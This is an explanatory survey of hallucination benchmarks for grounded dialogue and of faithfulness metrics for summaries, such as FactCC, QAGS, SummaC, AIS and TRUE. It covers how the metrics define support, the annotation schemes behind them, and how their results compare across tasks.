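# Hallucination benchmarks for grounded dialogue, and how they differ from faithfulness tests for summaries

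## What grounded dialogue is and what counts as support from a source

Grounded dialogue is conversation in which a computer system bases its replies on a given source, such as a Wikipedia passage, a news article or documents retrieved by a search. The language models behind these systems write fluently even when they depart from the source, and researchers use the term "hallucination" for content the source does not support. Hallucination benchmarks measure how often systems produce such content, or how well automatic methods detect it. Researchers also call the source "knowledge" or "grounding text", and may describe a supported reply as "faithful", "attributable" or "consistent", depending on the paper.

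Much recent work studies the problem as part of retrieval-augmented generation, where a system first searches a collection of documents and then writes from what it found. In *VISTA*, Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025) chose this setting to keep the question manageable. They ask whether a reply keeps to the evidence the system received, without considering whether some other source would support it.

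### The task

*Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the BEGIN benchmark, defines the task as follows. At turn n, the system receives the dialogue history H = (u₁, …, uₙ₋₁) and a source Kₙ = (k₁, …, kⱼ), made up of pieces such as sentences. It must produce a reply uₙ that coheres with H and is fully supported by some non-empty part of Kₙ. The person's last turn may be a remark rather than a question, so more replies are acceptable than in question answering.

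A system can meet one of these demands and fail the other. The reply "Sounds good" suits almost any conversation but conveys no information. *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) reports the opposite failure. Two linguists read the output of CTRL, a system trained to stay close to its source. In conversations about Wikipedia topics, 42% of its replies were supported by the source but did not fit what the other speaker had just written. Most of these replies copied large parts or all of the source.

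### Three datasets of human conversation

Most early benchmarks use three datasets of conversations between crowd workers. In *Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018), one worker, the apprentice, plays a curious learner and sees only the conversation. The other, the wizard, plays an expert and also sees Wikipedia paragraphs that a search engine retrieves at each turn. Before replying, the wizard selects the sentence most relevant to the intended reply, or "no sentence used". Wizards were told not to simply repeat the sentence and to make the information fun and engaging if they could. The dataset contains 22,311 dialogues on 1,365 topics.

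*A Dataset for Document Grounded Conversations* (Zhou, Prabhumoye and Black, 2018) introduces CMU-DoG, a set of 4,112 conversations between pairs of workers about 30 films. Each film has a document with four sections, one with basic facts and reviews and three with key scenes from the plot. A new section is shown after every few turns. In 2,128 conversations, only one worker sees the document and tries to persuade the other to watch or skip the film. In the other 1,984, both workers see the document and discuss it.

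*Topical-Chat* (Gopalakrishnan, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2023) dropped fixed roles for the two partners. The dataset, usually written as TopicalChat in other papers, has about 11,000 conversations of at least 20 turns. Each partner gets a reading set, usually a Washington Post article, the openings of related Wikipedia articles and "fun facts" from Reddit. Some pairs get identical sets. In other pairs, the partners get different fun facts or differently shortened Wikipedia text, so that each has something to tell the other.

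The amount of source text behind a reply varies widely between datasets. In the BEGIN paper, Dziri and colleagues report an average of 27 words for Wizard of Wikipedia, 215 for CMU-DoG and 271 for TopicalChat. Checking a Wizard of Wikipedia reply therefore means reading a sentence or two, while checking a TopicalChat reply means searching most of a page.

The three projects aimed for engaging, knowledgeable conversation and only loosely enforced use of the source. TopicalChat let workers mark a message as drawn from personal knowledge. CMU-DoG forbade outside knowledge to a worker who was the only one with the document, yet its replies go beyond the source about as often as those in the other two datasets. Dziri and colleagues had linguists judge 200 human replies from each dataset and found that 62.0% of those from Wizard of Wikipedia, 66.5% from CMU-DoG and 63.9% from TopicalChat were wholly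 or partly unsupported. The most common kind of unsupported content was talk about the speaker's own opinions, feelings and experiences. Systems trained on these conversations therefore learn from human replies, most of which go beyond the source.

### Entailment and the definition of support

The most formal definition of support comes from Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022), in *FAITHDIAL*, whose benchmark FaithDial consists of Wizard of Wikipedia conversations with the unsupported replies rewritten. A reply uₙ is faithful to the source Kₙ if Kₙ has a non-empty subset Γₙ such that

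Γₙ ⊨ uₙ.

The symbol ⊨ stands for entailment, which means that the reply is true in every possible situation where all the sentences in Γₙ are true. A reply must rest on one or more facts from the source.

A source used in the BEGIN paper explains that New York City consists of five boroughs, which became a single city in 1898. This source entails "New York City has more than three boroughs" and contradicts "New York City has four boroughs". It neither entails nor contradicts "Brooklyn has more inhabitants than any other borough", because it contains no population figures. Entailment runs in only one direction here, since a city with more than three boroughs need not have five. An entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, predicts which of the three relations holds. For the sentence about Brooklyn, it might return probabilities of 0.06 for entailment, 0.02 for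 contradiction and 0.92 for neither, and a metric could use the 0.06 as the reply's support score.

Human annotators cannot check every possible situation, so Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) give them a simpler test in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. The annotator writes out the reply's full meaning in context as a sentence, s, and then considers whether an ordinary reader would accept "According to P, s", where P is the source passage. In their example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system answers "he was 25 years old". Here, s names Harrison and the album. The reply passes because the passage gives his birth date, 25 February 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968, although it never states his age. The reader has to subtract one date from the other and assume that "his debut solo album"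 in the passage means Harrison's. That assumption does not strictly follow from the passage, but an ordinary reader makes it without noticing, and human labels of support depend on many small assumptions like it.

### Supported and true

The sentence about Brooklyn is true, but as a reply based on the passage about the boroughs it would still count as a hallucination, because nothing in the passage supports it. The BEGIN paper and the audit of the three datasets apply this rule, as does *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of metrics across summaries, dialogue and other tasks. *TRUE* argues that a judgement of truth in the world at large depends on the knowledge, values and beliefs of whoever makes it, whereas two people can compare a reply with the same page. Under this rule, a reply that repeats an error in its source passes, so Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to other measures.

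Researchers who study summaries have agreed less about what counts as support. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) discuss a news article about the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. The article never gives the year of the election, but both the human summary and one system's summary correctly put it in 2016. They call such content a factual hallucination, and argue that a summary may include it when background knowledge improves the summary.

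Unsupported replies are often also false, and readers can't identify them by their style. In the BEGIN paper's opening example, a user who has never been to New York City asks to hear more about it. The system, a GPT-2 model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia, is given a passage about the five boroughs but replies that the state of New York is the most populous in the United States and has over 46,000 large metropolitan areas. The reply is grammatical, close to the topic and encyclopedic in tone, but the passage supports neither claim.

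### What a reply does that a summary does not

Maynez and colleagues describe summarization as producing a shorter version of a document while preserving its information content, so the document should support every sentence in the summary. Rashkin and colleagues treat a summary as an interaction with no user turns and one system turn.

*Q²* (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, 2021) points out that dialogue replies mix facts with personal opinions, questions to the user and chit-chat, and that consistency with the source is irrelevant to much of this. FaithDial requires its bot to give only information that the source supports, and to do so conversationally, with follow-up questions and invitations to comment. When the source does not contain the answer, the bot must admit that it does not know and continue the conversation with what the source does offer. In one dialogue, a user who is terrified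 of sharks asks, "Do you surf?" The original human wizard said they loved surfing. The rewritten reply explains that a virtual bot cannot surf, sympathises about the sharks, and gives a fact from the source about how surfers ride a wave. A check of 500 rewritten replies found that supported ones commonly combined facts with follow-up questions, acknowledgements of the previous turn, or opinions traceable to the source.

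That surfing reply also exposes a gap in the formal definition. A Wikipedia sentence about waves does not entail that the speaker is a bot, or that the speaker is sorry. Read literally, Γₙ ⊨ uₙ would rule out replies that FaithDial's rules require. Researchers treat such statements in incompatible ways. *TRUE* leaves opinions and chit-chat out of what a metric has to check. The audit of the three datasets counts personal opinions as hallucinations if they have no basis in the source. Lewis and colleagues put abstentions, where the system declines to answer or expresses uncertainty, in a separate category. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these choices was made.

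### Benchmarks for systems and tests of metrics

Some benchmarks score dialogue systems by giving each one the same conversations and counting its unsupported replies. FaithDial can serve this purpose, and researchers still use it. For example, *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* (2026) uses a Claude model to judge whether replies on FaithDial are grounded. A newer benchmark, *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), puts 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and coding to a range of models, requires citations, and checks whether the cited material supports the answers. The strongest configuration tested, Opus 4.5 with web search, had a hallucination rate of about 30%.

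A meta-evaluation tests metrics on a fixed set of replies. People label the replies, metrics score them, and the result measures how well the scores agree with the people's labels. BEGIN is one such test, with 12,288 replies that four systems produced from the three datasets, and *TRUE* is another. *K-FinHallu* (2026) applies the idea to hallucination detectors in long Korean conversations about finance.

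The distinction matters because benchmarks that test systems usually rely on a metric. Suppose a judge model catches 80% of unsupported replies and wrongly flags 10% of supported ones. A system whose true rate of unsupported replies is 30% will score 31% (24 points from correct flags and 7 from false ones). A system whose true rate is 10% will score 17%. The two systems are still ranked correctly, but the better one's rate is overstated by 7 percentage points.

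### The statistics

Precision and recall separate a metric's two kinds of error, wrong flags and missed cases. Precision is the share of the metric's flags that are right, and recall is the share of unsupported replies it catches. Suppose people find 40 unsupported replies among 100, and a metric flags 50 replies, including 30 of those 40. Its precision is 30/50, or 60%, and its recall is 30/40, or 75%. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here about 0.67. It stays close to the lower figure, so a metric with perfect precision and 10% recall gets an F1 of only 0.18.

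Precision, recall and F1 all depend on which class the researcher is trying to detect. Honovich and colleagues tested Q², a metric that generates questions from a reply and compares the answers in the reply with those in the source. Its F1 was 0.793 for detecting unsupported replies and 0.749 for detecting supported ones, using the same scores and cut-off. The macro-average, which gives both classes equal weight regardless of size, was 0.771.

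Most metrics return a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off below which a reply counts as unsupported. ROC AUC avoids this choice by measuring the chance that a randomly picked supported reply scores higher than a randomly picked unsupported one, with ties counting half. If three supported replies score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two unsupported ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the supported reply scores higher in four of the six possible pairs. The AUC is therefore 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. A high AUC does not supply a usable cut-off. If every supported reply scored above 0.9 and every unsupported one between 0.6 and 0.8, the AUC would be 100%, but a cut-off of 0.5 would still count every unsupported reply as supported.

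These figures all treat human labels as the standard, so researchers also report how much the annotators agree beyond chance. For two annotators, Cohen's kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). If two people agree on 86 of 100 replies and each marks half the replies as unsupported, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.72. If each instead marks 90 as unsupported, chance agreement rises to 82% and kappa falls to 0.22. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups of annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing labels.

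The main datasets do fairly well on these measures. Alpha is 0.7 for BEGIN and 0.832 for the VISTA annotations, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.75 for FaithDial's support categories and 0.853 for the Q² dataset. These figures can't be used to rank the datasets, because the annotators had different tasks. BEGIN's annotators gave each whole reply one of three labels. For Q², three of the paper's authors made yes-or-no decisions on a set of replies that excluded supported replies that were only chit-chat. The VISTA annotators sorted single claims into five categories.

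## How faithfulness tests for summaries work

Researchers developed three main kinds of faithfulness test for summaries between 2019 and 2021. One trains a classifier on deliberately corrupted sentences, another checks whether the summary and its source yield the same answers to questions, and a third runs an entailment model on pairs of source and summary sentences. Most of this work used two collections of news articles. CNN/DailyMail pairs each article with a summary of about three sentences, assembled from editors' bullet points. XSum uses the introductory sentence of a BBC article as the summary and the rest of the article as the source.

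The older standard score, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) illustrates its weakness with the sentence "I am writing my paper in Vancouver". Adding "not" after "am" reverses the meaning, but the two versions still share nearly all their words.

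The datasets also produce different styles of summary. Durmus, He and Diab (2020) found in *FEQA* that systems trained on CNN/DailyMail are largely extractive, meaning that they copy the source's wording. One system copied 35% of its sentences whole from the article and another 34% from an unbroken part of an article sentence. When trained on XSum, the same system copied no sentences in either way, and its summaries were abstractive, meaning that they restated the article in other words. Excluding copied sentences, an average of 70% of annotators judged a sentence from the CNN/DailyMail summaries faithful, compared with 40% for XSum.

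### FactCC: a classifier trained on corrupted sentences

Early entailment models, used as ready-made faithfulness tests, performed poorly on whole articles and had been trained on pairs of short sentences. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, tested one and got a balanced accuracy of 51.5%, where guessing scores 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported texts that a metric accepts and the share of unsupported texts that it flags.

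FactCC is a classifier that reads a whole article and one summary sentence and labels the sentence consistent or inconsistent with the article. No large set of labelled summaries existed to train it on, so its training examples were generated from CNN/DailyMail articles. The supported examples are sentences picked at random from the articles, along with versions translated into another language and back, which changes the wording but usually keeps the meaning. Rules create the unsupported examples by swapping a name or number for another from the same article, changing a pronoun, or adding or removing a "not". One number swap, for example, turns a $12.6 million lien into a $3.45 million one. Occasional words in both kinds of example were also duplicated or deleted so that the classifier would tolerate clumsy writing.

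FactCC reached a balanced accuracy of 74.2% on 503 sentences from real systems. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) measured 75.9% on the same sentences but only 57.6% on labelled XSum summaries. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021), a survey, points out that the rules used to create FactCC's training data can't easily simulate every type of error. One gap is that the replacement names and numbers all come from the article itself, so FactCC never trained on invented material, which is very common in XSum summaries.

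### FEQA and QAGS: comparing answers to questions

If a summary is faithful, a question about it should have the same answer in the source. Wang and colleagues turned this idea into a metric called QAGS. A program picks out names and noun phrases in the summary, and a language model writes questions that they answer. After discarding duplicates and other poor questions, QAGS keeps 20. A second model answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the summary. QAGS scores each pair of answers by the words they share, using F1, and averages the scores.

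Their example is a report of a rugby match in which Joel Moon scored his first try of the season. The summary credits the try to Kevin Sinfield. Asked who scored a first try of the season, the model answers "Kevin Sinfield" from the summary and "Joel Moon" from the article, which scores 0. Asked who was sent to Leeds for the first time, it answers "Ryan Hall" from the summary and gives no answer from the article, which also scores 0. Asked about the number of matches, it answers "six matches" from both, which scores 1. With only these three questions, the summary would score 0.33.

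FEQA, by Durmus and colleagues, uses a shorter procedure. It hides a phrase in a summary sentence, generates a question about the phrase, and compares the answer found in the article directly with the hidden words. Both metrics generate their questions from the summary, which makes them suitable for finding unsupported content. Questions generated from the article would instead reveal what the summary left out.

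QAGS and FEQA were each compared with human labels using the Pearson correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no linear relationship. QAGS scored 0.55 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.17 on XSum, while the best metrics based on shared words scored 0.30 and 0.13. FEQA scored 0.32 and 0.26 on the same datasets, using its own set of human labels. Both beat the older metrics, but a correlation of 0.17 gives little guidance about any single summary.

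Maynez and colleagues got a worse result from their own question-based test. Its rank correlation with human labels on XSum was only 0.04, while an entailment model reached 0.43. One faulty summary stated that a coal mine had collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine". The generated question was about the type of mine, which the article gave as "coal", and no question covered the rest of the sentence. Correct answers can also lose points because of their wording. When all eight words are counted, FEQA gives "the President of the United States Donald Trump" an F1 of only 0.4 as a match for "Donald Trump". Durmus and colleagues checked 100 questions by hand and found that the answering model had behaved correctly on 78.

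### SummaC: entailment between pairs of sentences

Laban and colleagues returned to entailment models and traced their failure to the length of the text. In one example, a model given a whole article and a three-sentence summary assigned a 0.91 probability of entailment, although nothing in the article supported the last sentence. The model detected the unsupported sentence when it compared single sentences instead.

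SummaC therefore splits both texts into sentences and runs the entailment model on every pair. If Eᵢⱼ is the probability that source sentence i entails summary sentence j, and the summary has N sentences, the score is

(1/N) × Σⱼ maxᵢ Eᵢⱼ.

SummaC gives each summary sentence the score of the source sentence that supports it best, then averages these scores. In the three-sentence example, the sentences score 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the summary scores 0.67.

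Here is the full calculation for a two-sentence summary of a three-sentence source, with invented scores:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Source sentence 3 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Maximum | 0.95 | 0.20 |

The mean of 0.95 and 0.20 is 0.575. The low score in the second column shows where the problem is, but in a longer text the mean can be high despite one low score. For example, nine sentences at 0.95 and one at 0.05 average 0.86.

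This version of SummaC needs no training beyond the entailment model and had an average balanced accuracy of 72.1% across six sets of labelled summaries. A second version, which replaces the maximum with a small trained component that uses all the scores for a summary sentence, reached 74.4%. QuestEval, a question-based metric that takes questions from both texts, scored 69.4%. SummaC processed about 430 articles a minute, compared with 20 to 40 for the question-based metrics.

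Comparing one sentence with one sentence causes problems when a summary combines facts. In an example from Durmus and colleagues, a capybara called Joejoe is in Las Vegas in the first source sentence, and "he" has nearly 60,000 Instagram followers in the second. The summary "Capybara Joejoe has almost 60,000 followers" follows from the two together but from neither alone, because it isn't clear from the second who "he" is. Using blocks of two source sentences should help in such cases, although it raised the trained version's average only from 74.4% to 74.7%.

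### Who labelled the summaries, and in what units

The accuracy figures depend on human labels produced in very different ways. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) collected ratings of whole summaries. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) had annotators classify the errors in each sentence. The table compares these two sets of labels with three from the papers above.

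| Labelled set | Material | Annotators | Unit and label |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC, from Kryściński and colleagues | 1,434 sentences from CNN/DailyMail summaries | The paper's authors | Sentence: consistent or not |
| XSum annotations, from Maynez and colleagues | 2,500 summaries of 500 articles | Three trained annotators | Span of words: kind of hallucination |
| QAGS, from Wang and colleagues | 235 CNN/DailyMail and 239 XSum summaries | Three crowd workers | Sentence: consistent or not |
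| SummEval, from Fabbri and colleagues | 1,600 summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles | Three experts and five crowd workers | Whole summary: 1 to 5 on four qualities |
| FRANK, from Pagnoni and colleagues | 2,250 summaries from both datasets, with 4,942 sentences | Three crowd workers | Sentence: factual or not, then type of error |

Maynez and colleagues distinguish two kinds of hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the article, as when a system called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor" because the article mentioned both Khan and the mayoralty. An extrinsic one adds something the article doesn't contain, such as the first name "Nigel" for a politician called Zac Goldsmith. Counting only words that all three annotators marked, between 73% and 79% of each system's summaries contained a hallucination, as did 77% of the journalists' own sentences. In a second round,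 annotators checked the facts on Wikipedia and Google and found that over 90% of the systems' extrinsic hallucinations were wrong.

The journalists' rate is high largely because XSum separates the first sentence from the rest of the article. That sentence often contains details, such as a person's first name, that the rest of the article never repeats. Wang and colleagues found that this made errors hard to judge, so they put the sentence back at the top of the article for both their annotators and their metric. A first name found only in that sentence therefore counts as supported in their labels but as a hallucination in the other set of XSum labels. Even with the sentence restored, their annotators agreed less on XSum than on CNN/DailyMail, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.34 versus 0.51.

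FRANK sorts errors in summaries into seven types, which its paper illustrates with an article about the approval of the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary could get the relation wrong (the vaccine "was rejected"), the entity (a COVID-19 vaccine was approved) or the circumstances (approval came in 2014). It could use "they" without making clear who is meant, or put the steps of developing the vaccine in the wrong order. It could add a fact from outside the article, or be too ungrammatical to check. Annotators found at least one error in 92% of XSum summaries and 43% of CNN/DailyMail summaries. They agreed fairly well on whether a sentence was factual, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.58, but less well on the type of error, at 0.39.

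SummEval rates summaries on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and only consistency concerns whether the source supports the summary. The crowd workers had trouble distinguishing these qualities. One accurate summary that contained the phrase "camera camera camera" got 5.0 for consistency from the experts and 3.2 from the crowd. Across the whole set, the correlation between expert and crowd ratings was close to zero. The experts also disagreed at first, but their agreement (alpha) rose from 0.41 to 0.71 after a second round, in which they could see one another's scores and revisited large differences.

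To compare metrics across such datasets, Laban and colleagues had to convert every label to consistent or inconsistent. They counted a SummEval summary as consistent only if all three experts gave it a 5, and a FRANK summary if most annotators found no error. For the XSum annotations, they treated both kinds of hallucination as inconsistent. Under these rules, 91% of summaries were consistent in SummEval and 10% in the XSum annotations. A metric that accepted every summary would have those same accuracies, so they chose balanced accuracy instead.

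### Applying the calculation to a reply

Suppose a user mentions a coming trip to New York, and the source is a passage about the city's five boroughs. The system replies, "That sounds like a great trip! New York City has five boroughs. Have you been there before?" No sentence in the passage entails the acknowledgement or the question, so the highest entailment score for each might be 0.05, while the sentence about the boroughs might get 0.95. The reply's SummaC score is the average, (0.05 + 0.95 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.35, although the passage supports its only factual claim.

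The two-sentence summary scored 0.575 even though half its content was unsupported. Any cut-off low enough to accept the reply would also accept that summary. Removing the acknowledgement and the question would raise the reply's score to 0.95, so a developer who optimised a system for SummaC would push it to stop conversing. The result can be a system like CTRL, which often copied its source without responding to the other speaker.

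The low score comes from treating every sentence as a report of the source, which is reasonable for a news summary. FactCC also treats sentences this way, since it must label each one consistent or inconsistent. Question-based metrics are a partial exception. "That sounds great!" may not affect the score because it contains no name or noun phrase to ask about. But "I love surfing" would prompt a question about what the speaker loves, which an encyclopedia article wouldn't answer.

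All three designs also treat the source as the only evidence. They take only the source and the text to be judged as input, not anything another person has said. If the user mentions flying in May and the system replies "You're flying in May, so book soon", the conversation supports the first part of the reply, but a source such as a Wikipedia passage about New York does not.

Finally, a summary doesn't have to respond to a particular person. SummEval defines relevance as selecting important content from the source, and none of its four qualities measures whether the text responds to what someone said. A reply that copied a sentence about the boroughs in response to a question about hotels could get a nearly perfect SummaC score. Researchers have nevertheless used these tests on dialogue, sometimes with changes, as *TRUE* did when it evaluated metrics on summaries and conversations together.

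### Summary tests in 2025 and 2026

Newer benchmarks use text from large language models, whose errors are often harder to spot. For *FaithBench* (2025), human experts labeled summaries by ten such models. The benchmark covers 75 articles and deliberately uses difficult cases, on which existing detectors disagreed. Most detectors tested on it had an accuracy near 50%.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) soon improved on that result with FaithJudge, a method that gives a judge model human-annotated examples of hallucinations. The method's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of judge. On FaithBench, the paper reports a balanced accuracy of 84.0% with OpenAI's o3-mini, but only 60.8% with Llama 3.1 8B.

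*RAGTruth* (2024) extended hand labelling beyond summaries. It contains nearly 18,000 responses in which annotators marked any unsupported words. The responses cover three tasks: summarizing news, answering questions from retrieved passages, and describing structured data in prose. According to *LUMINA* (2025), they come from six models, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2. These models are now old, but researchers still test detectors on the set, as in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026).

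*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026), the broadest collection, combines six human-labelled datasets into a benchmark of 6,461 examples. It includes FaithBench, RAGTruth and a re-annotated version of the XSum summaries from Maynez and colleagues. Detectors must identify which words are unsupported, which is stricter than judging a whole summary. The share of unsupported words ranges from 3% in RAGTruth's summaries to 47% in the XSum ones, which come from systems older than today's large language models.

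Like FactCC, a Llama 2 model trained on RAGTruth did worse on unfamiliar data. Its word-level F1 was 0.835 on RAGTruth's own summaries, but 0.323 on FaithBench and 0.357 on the XSum set. GPT-5-mini, prompted to reason before answering and given no special training, had more consistent scores of 0.541, 0.387 and 0.514 on the same three datasets. It is a small model, so larger judge models may score higher.

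Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. GPT-5-mini's answers overlapped with 75% of the passages that annotators had marked. Huang and Lane used GPT-5.4 to review the 2,524 passages that GPT-5-mini missed entirely, and it classified 64% of the misses as annotator mistakes. No person checked those classifications, so the 64% figure is only a rough indication.

SHAM-Bench covers six tasks: summarization, translation, writing biographies, describing structured data, and answering questions with or without a supplied source. Summaries make up 56% of the examples, and none of the tasks is dialogue. Huang and Lane included only datasets in which people had marked the exact unsupported words. This rules out dialogue sets such as BEGIN, which gives each reply a single label. Their data format has fields for a question, a source, a response and the marked words, but no separate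 field for the earlier turns of a conversation.

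## The view that one test can serve summaries and dialogue

Support is a relation between two texts, and its definition is the same whether the second text is a summary or a reply. Researchers who favour a shared test conclude that people can label both under the same instructions, and that a good metric should work on both. Rashkin and colleagues developed this view by designing one procedure for human judges, and *TRUE* developed it by comparing automatic metrics on datasets from four tasks.

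The view also has practical appeal. *TRUE* points out that research teams usually build a dataset and a metric for one task and test the metric only there. A developer then can't tell whether a metric that works on news summaries will also work on a chatbot. With shared labels, researchers can test each new metric on all the existing data, which may reveal weaknesses that don't show up in a single task.

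### AIS: one procedure for human judges

Rashkin and colleagues call their framework Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS. It extends the "According to P, s" test to sentences that depend on their context. Let c stand for the context of a sentence s, which consists of the earlier turns and the time of speaking. The sentence is attributable if four conditions hold:

1. The system supplies a source passage P along with s.
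2. A reader can tell what s means in c.
3. The full meaning of s in c, written E(c, s), is a statement that makes sense by itself once the reader knows the time.
4. An ordinary reader would accept "According to P, E(c, s)".

The two tasks differ only in context, since a summary has no earlier turns. Once annotators have used the earlier turns of a dialogue to work out who or what a reply refers to, they can compare the reply with its source just as they would a summary.

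Annotators apply the definition in two stages. They first read the text and any earlier turns without the source, and decide whether they can understand everything in the text. If they can, they then see the source and decide whether it supports every piece of information in the text. Rashkin and colleagues found it crucial to hide the source during the first stage, because readers can use it to fill in what an unclear text leaves out.

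Five annotators judged each text, and the majority decided. The AIS score is the share of understandable texts that are attributable, so readers also need to know what share annotators understood. For example, one system answered questions without access to the source. Annotators understood 57.8% of its answers and found 25.2% of those attributable, so only about 15% of all its answers were both understandable and attributable.

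The study covered four datasets, with 200 texts from each system. Two were Wizard of Wikipedia and CNN/DailyMail. The third, QReCC, consists of conversations in which a user asks a series of questions, and in the fourth, ToTTo, systems describe highlighted cells in a table.

| Material | AIS scores of systems | AIS score of human-written texts | Agreement on support (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QReCC answers | 21.8–87.9% | 87.8% | 0.76 |
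| Wizard of Wikipedia replies | 19.8–92.4% | 15.6% | 0.79 |
| CNN/DailyMail summaries | 87.2–99.4% | 54.1% | 0.69 |
| ToTTo descriptions | 85.1–88.6% | 91.0% | 0.74 |

These results favour using the same procedure for both. Annotators agreed at least as well on conversations as on summaries. As expected, the highest score for summaries went to a system that only copies sentences, and the highest for Wizard of Wikipedia went to one trained to stay close to its source. Conversations were also quicker to judge, averaging 73 seconds each by the end of the project, compared with 264 for summaries, mainly because news articles take longer to read.

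Rashkin and colleagues also tried three variations of the procedure on 200 summaries. One dropped the first stage, another replaced yes or no with a five-point scale, and the third had annotators judge each sentence separately. All three ranked the summarization systems in the same order as the original. Judging each sentence took almost a minute longer per summary, which is a reason to prefer one verdict for the whole text. However, the comparison included no dialogue, where a single reply may combine a fact, an opinion and a question.

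AIS is designed to measure only whether the source supports a response. In one QReCC conversation, a user asks in what era the British Invasion in music happened, and the system lists bands that were at its forefront. Although this doesn't answer the question, it passes because the source names those bands. A developer would need a separate measure of relevance.

Other researchers have adapted the procedure for their own tasks. *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering* (2023) kept both stages but used three raters per answer. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) applied the yes-or-no judgement to each source sentence to find which ones support an answer. It also describes AutoAIS, in which an entailment model replaces the human judges.

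### TRUE: one kind of label for 11 datasets

*TRUE* combines 11 datasets that people had already labelled. The five summary sets are FRANK, SummEval, the XSum annotations by Maynez and colleagues, and the two sets made for QAGS. The three dialogue sets are BEGIN, the replies labelled for the Q² paper, and DialFact, which Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced to test fact-checking in conversation. The other three are FEVER and VitaminC, which pair claims with evidence from Wikipedia, and PAWS, which contains pairs of sentences that share most of their words but may differ in meaning.

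*TRUE* reduced every label to a yes or no for the whole text. A FRANK summary counts as supported only if a majority of annotators accepted each of its sentences. A DialFact reply counts as unsupported if the evidence refutes it or doesn't settle the matter. *TRUE* also counts replies that BEGIN labels as generic as unsupported, although its own definition doesn't require chit-chat to match the source. It defends yes-or-no labels on the grounds that most of the datasets have no finer ones and that a developer filtering out bad replies needs a yes-or-no decision anyway.

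| Task | Dataset | Texts | Average source length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | FRANK | 671 | 548 |
| Summaries | SummEval | 1,600 | 359 |
| Summaries | XSum annotations | 2,500 | 383 |
| Summaries | QAGS, CNN/DailyMail | 235 | 318 |
| Summaries | QAGS, XSum | 239 | 351 |
| Dialogue | BEGIN | 836 | 23 |
| Dialogue | Q² | 1,088 | 23 |
| Dialogue | DialFact | 8,689 | 26 |
| Fact verification | FEVER | 18,209 | 59 |
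| Fact verification | VitaminC | 63,054 | 28 |
| Paraphrase | PAWS | 8,000 | 21 |

Earlier comparisons often measured how well metrics ranked whole systems. A metric can rank systems correctly and still be unreliable on individual texts, so *TRUE* used ROC AUC, which depends on the score of each text. The paper tested 12 metrics, including counts of shared words, entailment models and question-based metrics.

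Three metrics scored well above the rest. An entailment model with 11 billion parameters, which the team trained on Adversarial NLI (ANLI), averaged 81.5. SummaC averaged 81.4, and Q², the question-based metric designed for dialogue, averaged 80.7. The next best metric averaged 72.2. These averages leave out FEVER and VitaminC because SummaC's entailment model was trained on VitaminC, which includes examples from FEVER.

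The three metrics often made different mistakes. Averaging their scores for each text raised the mean AUC to 86.0. *TRUE* examined the cases where this average was right and at least one metric was wrong. In 85.2% of them, two metrics were right and outweighed the third.

A metric with an AUC of about 81 still makes many errors once someone picks a cut-off. With cut-offs tuned on the same data, the three metrics classified between 74.7% and 75.7% of texts correctly, and the ensemble 79.2%. Accuracy would probably be lower on new data.

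### Separate averages for summaries and dialogue

*TRUE* concludes from these averages that one metric can do well across tasks. It doesn't average scores separately for each task, but it does report them for each dataset. The table gives unweighted means of those scores for the five summary datasets and the three dialogue datasets.

| Metric | Summaries | Dialogue | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
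| FactCC | 70.6 | 61.1 | −9.5 |
| ANLI entailment model | 82.7 | 77.7 | −5.0 |
| SummaC | 80.2 | 81.2 | +1.0 |
| Q² | 77.9 | 82.2 | +4.3 |
| Ensemble | 84.6 | 86.5 | +1.9 |

Some metrics therefore transfer from summaries to dialogue better than others. SummaC, designed for summaries, worked about equally well on dialogue. FactCC, trained on corrupted sentences from news articles, scored almost ten points lower on dialogue, and its 55.3 on DialFact was not far above guessing. A developer choosing the best single metric on summaries would pick the ANLI model, which came last of the three leading metrics on dialogue.

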